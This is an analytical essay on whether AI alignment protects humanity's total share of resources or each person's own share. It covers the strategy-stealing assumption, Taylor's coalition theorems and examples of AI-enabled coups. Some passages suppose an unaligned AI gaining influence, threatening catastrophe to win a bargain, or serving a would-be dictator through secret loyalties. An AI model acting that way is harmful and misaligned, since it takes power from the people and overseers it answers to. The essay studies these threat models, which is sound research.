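# Humanity's share under aligned AI: does the total have to be preserved, or each person's part?

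## Two ways to read "humanity keeps its share"

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that do what the people using them want. Some arguments for solving it include the claim that if AI systems serve people, then people will still control about as much of the world's resources after powerful AI arrives as they do now, even if a few AI systems with their own goals are operating in the economy. "People" can mean humanity as a whole, or each person, company and country separately. If one family owned everything and no AI owned anything, the claim would be true in the first sense but false in the second, because nearly everyone would have lost their share.

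### Aligned AI, influence and shares

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". An unaligned AI pursues goals of its own. Christiano's definition makes alignment relative to whoever uses or owns the system, and leaves open what that person wants and what happens to other people. Under it, a trading system that ruins its owner's competitors on the owner's instructions is aligned.

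AI systems could win or lose money, land, energy, factories and data centres for their owners, along with political and military power. Writers on alignment often group these together because they serve almost any purpose. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts as power roughly whatever is useful to many different agents with many different aims. Christiano's similar term, "flexible influence", means resources or power whose holder can decide later what to use them for. Savings are much more flexible than a factory that can make only one product. Flexibility matters a good deal to humans, who have not settled what they want from the distant future, and less to a machine with one fixed goal.

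AI systems may run much of the property that people own, so measuring a share first requires a rule for who controls what. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano proposes that certain values control resources when "those resources are being applied in the service of those values". By this rule, a fund that an aligned AI manages for its owner counts as the owner's. If an unaligned AI manages it for its own ends, the fund counts as the AI's, even if the account is in a person's name.

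A share is the fraction of the world's resources or influence that a holder controls. All shares sum to 100%, so one holder's share can rise only if another's falls. Amounts can all rise together. If everyone's holdings double, everyone is richer but their shares stay the same. Bales distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things, and gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer. The researcher gains wealth and the patients gain health, without anyone having to become less able to do anything.

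Humans could therefore grow richer while their share shrinks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes this as "relative disempowerment": people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power, but AI systems command a growing part of the economy and make a growing part of its decisions. A model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows how far the two measures can drift apart. Humans and AI split one unit of resources, with humans getting the share x. The human payoff is

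$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx},$$

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e⁻¹. To be exactly as well off afterwards they need sx = 1, which means a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, a tenth of the world is enough, and humanity could lose 90% of the total without becoming any poorer than it was.

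Humanity's share can matter even to someone who cares only about living standards. As Mohseni points out, an AI with a large share can outbid people for land, energy and materials, and technology reduces how much of these a human body needs only up to a point. *Gradual Disempowerment* also counts it as a loss when humanity becomes less able to direct resources toward ends it has chosen, even if nobody's quality of life falls. If humanity owned a tenth of the world, people could live comfortably but would have little say over the rest.

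### The strategy-stealing idea

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019), Christiano imagined a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%, and hoped that at least 99% of the universe's resources would, in expectation, end up serving human purposes. The reasoning comes from *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, a post by Jessica Taylor about games in which players divide a fixed total. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each controlling as much as the AI and acquiring influence as effectively. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so the 99 groups together should end up with 99 times as much. This argument needs a defense of the claim that humans can copy the AI's strategies. Christiano named the premise behind that claim the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could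 use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent one that wins a similar amount of flexible influence.

The assumption is about groups. In the comments below the post, though, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) says a person might instruct an aligned AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". This would benefit a single user, whose rivals for influence include other users with aligned AI systems. It is easy to switch between "humans" and "I" in conversation, but a promise that humanity will keep its share of influence is different from a promise that each person will keep theirs.

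### The two readings

Write sᵢ(0) for the share of holder i at the start and sᵢ(1) for the same holder's share at the end, and let H be the set of human holders. On the *collective reading*, humans together keep their total against AI systems, however they divide it:

$$\sum_{i \in H} s_i(1) \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in H} s_i(0).$$

On the *individual reading*, every holder ends with the share it began with:

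$$s_i(1) = s_i(0) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The individual reading implies the collective one, because if each human's share is unchanged, so is the sum. The converse is false. In a world where Ann holds 60% of everything, Ben holds 39%, and an unaligned AI holds 1%, Ben could lose part of his share to Ann while humanity's total stayed at 99%.

| | Ann | Ben | AI | Human total | Collective reading | Individual reading |
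|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 39 | 1 | 99 | | |
| Nothing moves | 60 | 39 | 1 | 99 | holds | holds |
| Ann takes from Ben | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 | holds | fails |
| Ann and Ben level | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 99 | holds | fails |
| The AI takes from both | 50 | 30 | 20 | 80 | fails | fails |

In the ending where Ann takes from Ben, he loses 38 of his 39 points, about 97% of what he had. The collective reading allows this because no AI gains by it, and would allow it even if Ben lost everything. It also allows the ending in which Ann gives Ben 10.5 points and the two are level. The individual reading rules out both endings.

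The individual reading could be loosened to require only that each person keep at least their share, which would let both humans gain at the AI's expense, say to 60.6% for Ann and 39.4% for Ben. This changes almost nothing, because the humans can gain only one point between them. The choice of baseline, the distribution from which "keeping" is measured, matters more. If the baseline is present holdings, the individual reading requires 60% for Ann and 39% for Ben. It requires 49.5% for each if the baseline is an equal split of what humans own, and leaving the present distribution unchanged would then fail the requirement. From here on, the baseline is present holdings unless another is named.

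Philosophers who write about AI takeover have tended to define the central danger collectively. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for the case where humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world run by a single human dictator doesn't count, because a human still decides. By that definition, humanity's share is intact even if Ann holds 99% and has a loyal AI. Bales does call it disempowerment when a group of people uses AI to seize power from everyone else, but treats that as a separate problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the contrast sharper by observing that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to dominate humanity is aligned with some humans, those humans would hold "an unparalleled form of power concentration".

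A plain sum is also only one way to combine many people's positions into a single figure for humanity. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure individual power by the range of goals a person could reach. Someone who can reliably choose among k goals has log₂ k bits of power. They then combine people with a formula that gives the weak more weight. With their inequality parameter set to 1, the aggregate is −log₂ of the sum of 1/k over everybody. For one person with 16 options and another with 2, this is about 0.83 bits. If the first person drops to 8 options and the second rises to 4, the aggregate increases to about 1.42 bits, although the first person has lost half of their options. Heitzig and Potham list redistribution between humans among the likely effects of an AI that pursues their measure. A better-designed aggregate can therefore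 reflect how things are divided among people, which the sum of shares does not, but it still doesn't guarantee that any given person will keep what they have.

### In expectation and in outcome

Christiano hoped that humans would get 99% "in expectation", and Taylor's theorems are also about expected shares. A holder keeps a share in expectation if the holder's average share across all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, equals the starting share. Keeping it in outcome is a much stronger guarantee, because the share actually held afterwards must be at least as large as the starting share.

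Suppose Ann holds 60% of the world, Ben 39% and the AI 1%, and they hold a lottery for all of it, with one ticket per percentage point. Ann has a 60% chance of winning everything, so her expected share is still 60%. The same reasoning applies to Ben and the AI, so the lottery satisfies both readings on average. But after the draw, one of the three has everything, and there is a 1% chance that it is the AI.

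A promise can also guarantee humanity's total share without guaranteeing each person's part. Suppose the AI is certain to keep its 1%, and Ann and Ben draw lots for the other 99%, with Ann having a 60 in 99 chance of winning it all. Her expected share is still 60% and Ben's is still 39%. The collective reading now holds in outcome, whoever wins, but the individual reading holds only in expectation, because one of them is certain to get nothing.

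Whether this matters depends on what people want resources for. A donor who values the second half of the universe as much as the first can treat a 50% chance of getting everything as equal to a guaranteed half. Someone like Ben, who needs resources for food, is better off with the guaranteed half because losing the gamble would leave him with nothing to eat.

### Persons, firms and nations

The promise is made about companies and countries as well as people like Ann and Ben, but adding all three together can count the same resources twice. If a third of Ann's 60 points sit in a company she owns, then a list with Ann at 60, the company at 20, Ben at 39 and the AI at 1 adds up to 120 instead of 100. A calculation of shares has to use one level (people, companies or countries) and give each resource exactly one holder at that level.

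Preserving a country's share and preserving each citizen's share can lead to different results. Suppose a country has ten citizens who each hold 3% of the world's resources, for a total of 30%. If one citizen ends up with 29.1% and the other nine with 0.1% each, the country has kept its share, but nine of its ten citizens have lost nearly everything. Conversely, if every person's share stays constant but a rich citizen moves abroad, the country's share drops. For its citizens, a guarantee for each nation is therefore another collective guarantee, because it protects the total but lets whoever controls the division decide what each person gets.

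*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on what happens once AI can replace human labour, treats inequality within countries and between them separately for a related reason. A government might pay all its citizens an income from AI-derived wealth, but it would find it hard to extend the payments to foreigners. The essay warns that the result could be a world order resembling a caste system based on country of birth. National redistribution would therefore help Ben only if he and Ann were citizens of the same country.

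Companies are a further difficulty because a company's share need not be a human share. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations run by AI systems, which it calls A-corps, and considers the objection that successful ones will accumulate resources and so hasten humanity's loss of power. Under Christiano's accounting rule, such a firm's holdings count as human only to the extent that the firm serves human purposes. Influence can also shift without any change in ownership. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, includes a scenario in which people delegate more and more decisions to tools owned by the two leading AI companies. The owners of those companies thereby gain a say in how everyone else uses their own property.

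Some divisions that matter don't follow any of these levels. Most of Mohseni's results treat humanity as one party bargaining with AI, but one computed example separates out a small group that controls something the AI depends on, as the owners of chips and data centres might. Even with no alignment, that group stays above its pre-AI standard of living until the AI is nearly independent of humans. The rest of the population needs a highly aligned AI much earlier to do the same. Mohseni measures payoffs here, not shares, but an average across all humans would hide the split in either case.

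### Entrenchment and concentration

People who worry that AI will worsen inequality may fear either concentration or entrenchment. *Concentration* means that the gaps between holders widen and fewer of them own more. *Entrenchment* means that the present ranking and gaps become permanent. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of both when it says that current power imbalances "might be amplified and then turned immutable", but either can happen without the other.

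If Ann and Ben stay at 60 and 39 forever, their inequality is entrenched, but their shares have not become more concentrated. If Ann's share rises to 98 and Ben can still win back what he lost, there is concentration without entrenchment. If her share rises to 98 and stays there, inequality has grown and then become entrenched, which is the outcome the essay warns about.

The expert study defines the risk as power and resources gathering in groups with access to powerful AI, along with rising inequality. The definition does not require these changes to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that an argument for permanence has to explain why the available means of correction fail. For Ben, those means might be taxes, courts, elections or a better business idea. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital*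 gives one reason to think some of them could weaken. Once machines do the work, wealth consists of things an owner can go on controlling, so the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI might last a very long time. Christiano calls this a "crystallization of influence" and considers it plausible though far from certain.

### What the readings disagree about

Both readings count it as a loss when an unaligned AI takes resources from people, so both give a reason to work on alignment. They differ on gains that one human makes at another's expense. *Considerations for growing the pie*, an essay on whether altruists should enlarge the world's total or their own slice of it, classes averting AI takeover as enlarging the total and seeking a larger portion for one's own faction as enlarging the slice. The collective reading protects something that Ann and Ben both want protected, while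 the individual reading also settles how resources are divided between them, which they would otherwise fight over, in favour of whoever has more when shares are measured.

The individual reading takes more to prove than the collective one. An argument for the collective reading only has to show that humans together can match unaligned AI. An argument for the individual reading must also show that Ben can match Ann, who starts with more and may own better machines. If either gains at the other's expense, the individual reading fails, but the human total stays the same unless the AI benefits from their contest, for instance because they fight each other with resources they could have used to keep up with it.

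It is harder to say how the two readings differ on inequality. A promise to keep Ann at 60 and Ben at 39 looks designed to entrench the gap between them, while a promise to preserve only their total allows either an equal split or a 98-to-1 split. Which split the collective reading would lead to in practice depends on how aligned AI changes the odds between people who start with unequal amounts, which the definition doesn't specify.

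## The argument that only the human total has to be preserved

Christiano's argument for the collective reading splits the humans' 99% into 99 groups, each the size of the AI, and adds up what they win. The strategy-stealing assumption, that each group can do as well as the AI, is the part that needs defending. Christiano finds it most believable for plans that consist of gathering resources. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by running a business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and give its owner the profits.

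Copying in this sense doesn't require spying. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the post with Christiano in 2019, asked how an aligned AI could copy a plan that its users could not see or understand. Christiano replied that it would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find the plan. Dai objected that this procedure starts from a fixed long-term goal, which an aligned AI lacks because its users haven't settled on one. Christiano answered that an aligned AI can look for plans that would help with many different long-term goals. This is plausible for plans to acquire money and energy, which almost any goal requires, but less plausible for a plan that helps with only one goal.

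Other plans work by giving influence to someone else. For example, a person might prefer to work with people who share their values. A rival can copy this only if the rival's values are at least as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse isn't always true. In the 99-to-1 world, each human is a minority even though humans together are a majority.

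### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's post on coalitions gives the argument a mathematical form. Suppose there are n players, who all choose from the same list of actions. Their shares depend on these choices and on some fact x about the world that they may not know, such as which energy technology will turn out to be cheapest. If player i chooses aᵢ and receives the share sᵢ, the game is *unit-sum* when

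$$s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)\ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)=1.$$

It is *symmetric* when, for every reordering p of the players,

$$s_{p(i)}(x,a_1,\dots,a_n)=s_i(x,a_{p(1)},\dots,a_{p(n)}).$$

Symmetry means that the players' identities don't affect the shares. If two players swap actions, they also swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same.

A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions, so the members can randomize and can coordinate their random choices. Taylor's second theorem concerns large coalitions:

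**Theorem 2.** *Let k be a positive whole number. If a coalition contains at least k/(k+1) of the players in a symmetric unit-sum game, then for any policy of the other players, the coalition has a policy that gives it at least k/(k+1) of the total in expectation, whatever x is.*

To prove it, let H be the large coalition and O its opponents, who have m players and the policy π. If there are several opposing coalitions, O combines them and their policies. H has at least k/(k+1) of the n players, so O has at most n/(k+1), and H is at least k times as large as O. H can therefore form k teams of m players each, possibly with some players left over.

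Each team now draws a joint action from π, independently of the other teams and of O. The leftover players do anything they like, as long as they don't react to these draws. Any one team and O are then interchangeable, since they are the same size and draw from the same distribution. By symmetry they have the same expected share, e. If the leftover players expect L between them, the shares of the k teams, O and the leftover players add up to

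$$(k+1)e+L=1, \qquad L\ge 0.$$

So e is at most 1/(k+1). This is all that O can expect, and H gets the rest, which is at least k/(k+1). ∎

Christiano's figures follow if each of 100 players represents 1% of the world's resources and one of them is the AI. Then k = 99, m = 1 and there are no other players. Every human player adopts the AI's policy, each of the 100 players expects a 1/100 share, and the humans together expect 99/100. These are expected shares, and the actual shares may differ.

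The humans don't need to know x, because a technology that benefits the AI also benefits each team that copied it. They do need to know π, but von Neumann's minimax theorem makes this weakness less serious. Two coalitions dividing a fixed total are in effect two players with opposite interests. In a finite game of that kind, if both sides know equally little about x, the theorem ensures that whatever one side can secure after learning the other's policy, it can also secure with a policy chosen in advance. But the advance policy may require all the humans to coordinate their random choices in secret, and Taylor points out that a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the other way round. The copying policy requires secret coordination only within teams the size of O, and O must also coordinate in secret.

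Taylor also raises the problem of what copying would mean outside a game. The best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one already has, so a mining company can't copy a software company's actions one by one. The "actions" in the theorem therefore have to be something like general methods for turning one's own circumstances into resources. Taylor leaves open how to infer such a method from a rival's behaviour.

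### When the numbers do not divide evenly

With a 99-to-1 split, the theorem guarantees humans their full 99%, because 99% is exactly k/(k+1) when k is 99. Most splits don't equal k/(k+1) for any whole number k. If humans hold 60% and the AI 40%, the humans can form only one team as large as the AI, so k is 1 and the theorem guarantees them only half. In general, k + 1 is the number of times the AI's share fits into the whole, rounded down.

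| AI's starting share | Humans' starting share | Guaranteed human total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 15% | 85% | 83.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 51% | 49% | 0% |

The collective reading requires humans as a group to keep all of their starting share. Theorem 2 establishes this only in cases like the first row. The shortfall is small when the AI is small, and the guarantee disappears once humans are a minority.

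A better proof would not close the gap, because in some symmetric games a majority loses. In one such game, from the discussion of Taylor's post, five players each choose red or blue. Restated in shares, the players who chose the less popular colour split the total equally, and if everyone chooses the same colour, each gets a fifth. Suppose an unaligned AI controls two players, and the other three are humans, Cleo, Dan and Eve. The AI has one of its players choose red and the other blue.

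If the three humans all choose blue, the AI's red player is alone and takes everything. If two choose blue and one chooses red, the red group has one human and one AI player, and each gets half. The results are the same with the colours swapped. The humans began with 60% and can end with no more than 50%, even if they see the AI's choices before making their own.

The copying policy from the proof also harms one of the three. Cleo and Dan, the team that copies the AI, choose opposite colours and agree to share what they win. Two players are then already on each colour, so whichever one Eve picks becomes the more popular, and she gets nothing. Cleo and Dan rise from 20% each to 25%, Eve falls from 20% to zero, and the human total falls by ten points. In the proof, Eve's share is L, which only has to be non-negative.

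### Why a guarantee for the total does not cover each person

Theorem 2 assumes that groups of equal size can do equally well, and its conclusion is about the sum of what the human groups receive. The groups don't have to correspond to people, companies or countries. One could be a single billionaire's fortune and another the savings of a million strangers. Even if the second group ends up with its 1%, one of its members could have all of it.

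Christiano uses the example of a parliament to show why the level of groups matters. If the procedural rules are obscure, a faction may have manoeuvres that no other faction can copy. Strategy-stealing might still work for a group that could leave and set up a different parliament, but an individual member usually can't do that. Christiano isn't sure that it works even for groups.

No refinement of the proof could extend the guarantee to every person, because Taylor's other theorem rules that out.

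**Theorem 1.** *For any number of players and any ε > 0, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which any coalition with more than half the players can get at least 1 − ε of the total in expectation.*

The game works like a password. Each player chooses one of w words, and those who chose the most popular word split the total equally. (If two words tie, the one earlier in the list wins.) A majority coalition picks a word at random and all its members use it, which makes it the winning word. An outsider has a 1/w chance of guessing it, and a successful guess is worth less than 2/n, because more than n/2 coalition members take equal parts. There are fewer than n/2 outsiders, so together they expect less than

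$$\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{2}{n}=\frac{1}{w}.$$

With a thousand words, a coalition of 51 players out of 100 can expect more than 99.9% of the total, leaving less than 0.1% for the other 49 to share, even though the rules are the same for every player.

Suppose the hundred players are 99 people and an AI. If 51 of the people agree on a password, the human total rises above 99% while the other 48 people lose nearly everything. This outcome satisfies the collective reading but not the individual one. The excluded people can't protect themselves by copying the winners, because the strategy works only for a majority. Each person alone is a minority in this game, as each country would be in a game among countries.

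If the players are units of wealth instead of people, Theorem 2 does protect an individual owner, but only one who already owns most of the world's wealth. If Ann owns 60%, Ben 39% and the AI 1%, Ann controls 60 of the hundred units. Even if Ben and the AI act together, she has enough units to copy each of theirs once, so the theorem guarantees her half of the total. That is less than the 60% she started with, and an owner with 51% would have the same guarantee. Ben has no guarantee.

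The copying policy would keep both of them where they are if they both followed it. All hundred units would draw independently from the AI's policy and expect 1% each, so Ann would expect 60% and Ben 39%. But Ann could do better in the password game by giving all her units the same secret word and leaving Ben with almost nothing. Christiano's argument doesn't need her to refrain, since the human total would go up. (In other games a contest between Ann and Ben could lower it, which makes competition among humans a separate question.)

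### When symmetry does give each player an equal share

Symmetry protects everyone individually, in expectation, when all n players use the same policy and draw from it independently. All the players are then in the same position, so each expects exactly 1/n. If the players are units of wealth, this satisfies the individual reading in expectation. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which no player gains by changing policy while the others keep theirs.

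Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Equal Share* that the existence of such an equilibrium does little to protect any one player, because the others may not be playing it. In their example, three players each vote 0 or 1. If all three vote the same way, each gets a third of the total. Otherwise, the two who agree split the total and the third gets nothing. Everyone voting 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone voting 1. A player who follows the first equilibrium and votes 0 gets nothing if the other two follow the second and vote 1.

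*Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much two players can gain by colluding in the same game, which it calls "odd man out". If the pair both vote according to a single coin toss, the third player matches them at most half the time, and that player's expected share drops from a third to a sixth. If the pair have to randomize separately, they can't push the third player's expected share below a third. In this game, preventing communication during play would be enough to protect individuals.

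Reversing the rules removes that protection. In "odd man in", the player who differs from the other two takes everything. Two players who always make opposite choices shut out the third, who always matches one of them and gets nothing. The two don't have to communicate during play or intend this result, since two strangers with opposite habits would have the same effect. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that in some symmetric games, no strategy secures an equal share against opponents whose policies are fixed and independent but different from one another.

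According to *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021), one player in a finite symmetric zero-sum game can hold an equal share against everyone else combined if and only if the game has a *strong* symmetric equilibrium, meaning one from which no group of players can gain by changing strategies together. Ben would need the world economy to be a game in which no group gains by forming an alliance. Buck and colleagues describe such games as somewhat rare when there are more than two players.

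More hopeful results come from restricting what rivals do. Ge and colleagues assume that all the opponents use one common policy and change it slowly. In that setting a player can simply repeat, in each round, what one particular opponent did in the round before. Over T rounds the player's average payoff falls short of an equal share by at most

$$\frac{V+1}{T},$$

where V is a budget limiting how much the opponents' changes of policy can alter the player's payoffs over the whole period. This is strategy-stealing by an individual, and it works. Rivals don't have to be identical either, if the player meets them at random in a large enough pool. When n players sit down together from a pool of N, treating all the opponents as average members of the pool changes the expected payoff by at most 2(n−2)²/N. For tables of four and a pool of 10,000, that is 0.0008 on a scale from −1 to 1.

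A small investor in an anonymous market is in roughly this position, but a small country facing an alliance of larger ones isn't, because the alliance's members choose whom to exclude. Ge and colleagues also found that a player has to study its opponents even when their strategies don't change. In their voting-game experiment, each of the two opponents voted 1 in 51% of rounds and 0 in the rest. Programs that had trained against copies of themselves settled on voting 0, the worse choice, in 42% to 52% of runs, depending on the method, and on voting 1 in the rest. A program that learned from the opponents' behaviour always settled on 1. Opponents that adapted could still exploit all of these programs.

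### Where parity could fail

Theorem 2 assumes that a human group can do whatever an AI of the same size can do. Christiano lists eleven ways this could be false and considers alignment the most important. If people know how to build powerful AI but not how to make it serve them, building one is a good way to advance the AI's goals but not anyone else's. Solving alignment removes this asymmetry but leaves others.

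Humans are physically fragile, for instance. An AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, and people might have no equivalent threat. Christiano notes that machines could instead be the more vulnerable side, since they depend on complicated infrastructure. People can also be persuaded. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with others, but few would want to live that way. Some values may be easier to argue for than others, which would give their supporters a method that nobody else could use. An AI might also coordinate more easily than people do, or save more of what it earns.

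Moral scruples break parity between humans too. Christiano accepts that strong preferences about how to acquire resources would probably violate the assumption, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous. Wei Dai, for example, refused to invest in the AI company Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, so as not to contribute to the risk of catastrophe. By August 2025 the company was planning to raise money at 170 times that valuation. Dai could have copied the investors' strategy but thought it wrong to do so. Because other people invested, Dai's refusal did not reduce humanity's total, but it did lower Dai's share relative to theirs.

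### Conflicts that can destroy part of the total

Dai's main objection, which he restated in April 2026, is that real conflicts are not unit-sum. Wars and technological races can leave both sides with less, and some players mind this more than others. Dai illustrates the problem with a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
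| A wins | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. If A presses, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A surrenders, B wins. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, and so expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing first, and 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing.

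A is at a disadvantage whichever side moves first, because A would much rather see B win than see everything lost, while B is indifferent between A's victory and ruin. If B goes first and passes, A's best reply is also to pass, which is worth 2.5 to A. B would expect only 1.5 from that and gets 1.8 by pressing, so B presses at once. A then has no chance of winning, and there is a 40% chance that both lose. A can copy B's action, but it can't become as willing to risk disaster without changing what it wants.

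Christiano had already described a similar failure, which he called "value-sensitive bargaining". Suppose 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents can't make the same threat, because they would lose nearly everything by carrying it out. If they give in, their share falls from 99% to 50%. Christiano took no firm view of how serious this was, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

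A shrinking total doesn't always upset the shares. In another of Dai's models, two players each own half of a galaxy and burn some of it in a race to colonize a second one. A player who burns c_A while the other burns c_B ends up with

$$U_A=(0.5-c_A)+\frac{c_A}{c_A+c_B}.$$

In equilibrium, each player burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what they own. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of the full galaxy they could have had without the race. The race destroys a quarter of the total, but each player still owns half of what remains. Waste alone does not threaten either reading, provided the players start equal and want the same things.

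Unequal starting positions change the result. Suppose humans, acting as one player, own 99% of the first galaxy and an unaligned AI owns 1%. Under the same rules, the AI burns everything it has, because burning that small amount wins it a much larger amount of the second galaxy. The humans' best reply is to burn 0.09 of a galaxy, which wins them 90% of the second one. They end up with 1.8 galaxies and the AI with 0.1, so the human share falls from 99% to about 95%. Humans could have kept 99% through strategy-stealing, by copying the AI and burning everything too, as in Theorem 2, but they would have ended up with only 0.99 of a galaxy. People who care about what they can do with resources would be foolish to choose that.

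How much this matters depends on how close the long-run contest is to one over a fixed total. Christiano argues that it is fairly close, because what civilisation can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can affect yet. Present decisions might speed up or delay reaching them by decades, which is very little on an astronomical timescale. Extinction is the large exception. In the 2026 exchange, Dai countered that a race for the stars could itself burn a large fraction of the available resources. Others replied that colonising probes could travel at close to the speed of light using a tiny fraction of those resources, so burning more would gain little. Neither side produced a calculation that settled the question, and even a reassuring answer would not address the problem of threats.

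Christiano argues that a large human coalition facing threats doesn't have to rely on copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". In Dai's game, A has no move that takes away B's button, but a coalition with 99% of the world's resources might be able to prevent an AI with 1% from building one. The coalition would have to find out in time and agree to act, and prevention helps much less against a weapon that already exists. Where prevention works, it protects the human total better than Theorem 2 does, since the humans no longer need to match the AI at everything it might try. It doesn't give Ben comparable protection, because his 39% is also a minority and the majority decides what counts as bad.

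## The argument that each person or group must keep its own share

Under the collective reading, Ben keeps only what Ann lets him keep. Four arguments support protecting him better: one person could end up with humanity's whole share, AI systems obey particular owners, people want different things from the future, and few people will join a human coalition that leaves them with nothing.

The protection could take several forms. A *floor* is a minimum that everyone keeps, however rich others become. A *voice* is some say in the decisions that shape everyone's future. The individual reading requires the third form, an *exact share*, which for Ben is 39%.

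### One ruler with obedient AI

Suppose Ann uses AI to take everything Ben owns. Her systems follow her orders, so they are aligned, and humanity still has its 99%. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how a small group might seize a country this way in *AI-enabled coups*. In the online discussion of their work, one commenter wrote "Seems like alignment is working" about an imagined case in which AI systems take over a country and then hand the power to whoever gave the order.

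A would-be dictator has always needed other people, such as soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and officials, who can stall. *Extreme power concentration*, a report by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that a leader with an AI workforce wouldn't have to persuade nearly that many. Will MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarises the three dangers that the coup researchers identified. AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of to institutions, they could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group could have sole access to systems that excel at strategy, hacking or weapons design. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that people with privileged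 access could use AI to persuade key decision-makers one by one.

Ann might not need a coup. 80,000 Hours also describes a scenario, which it considers speculative, where a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than everyone else until it owns more than 99% of the world's resources.

At least one AI developer does not regard human control alone as good enough. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, which list a global takeover by AI or by a group of humans, including Anthropic, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

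If only humanity's total share matters, a human takeover is a complete success and an AI takeover a complete failure. Davidson questions this ranking in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note. He expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution often favoured selfishness, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. But the comparison has to be between the people and AIs that would take over the world, and neither group is average.

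An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose humans average 0 on a scale of moral character, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows much about what their values will be. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the average human usurper would score about −1.5 and the average AI usurper about −2.8. AI systems would then have better character than humans on average, but those that seized power would be worse than the humans who did.

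Davidson thinks a cut-off of this kind exaggerates the danger from AI. An AI that seizes power has clearly not learned to respect laws and other people's property, but it may still have learned decent long-term goals, whereas a person who would seize the world may well be vengeful or sadistic. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. His main doubt is that developers may come to train AI mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, with little training in kindness.

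Many readers disagreed in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, and that an AI with such goals is much more likely than a human to cause extinction. Extinction is permanent, while life under a tyrant could still improve. Another answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone. Even the ruler's death might not help, because a government run by AI could keep enforcing the ruler's values, as 80,000 Hours points out.

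A human takeover could be terrible for nearly everyone while humanity's share stays at 99%. This example counts against the collective reading even if Davidson is wrong about which takeover is worse.

The best reply is that Ann might rule well. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human) argues that most people are good in good circumstances, and that no circumstances are better than absolute security with an obedient, truthful superintelligence to consult. It puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%. 80,000 Hours accepts that a ruler who can't lose power has less reason to torture dissidents and might let everyone live in luxury, but doesn't find these points very convincing. Ann also may not become wiser with time, because, as *The value of moral diversity* points out, a dictator may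 be surrounded by people who depend on the dictator for everything and won't argue for different values. A truthful AI could argue with Ann only if she wanted it to.

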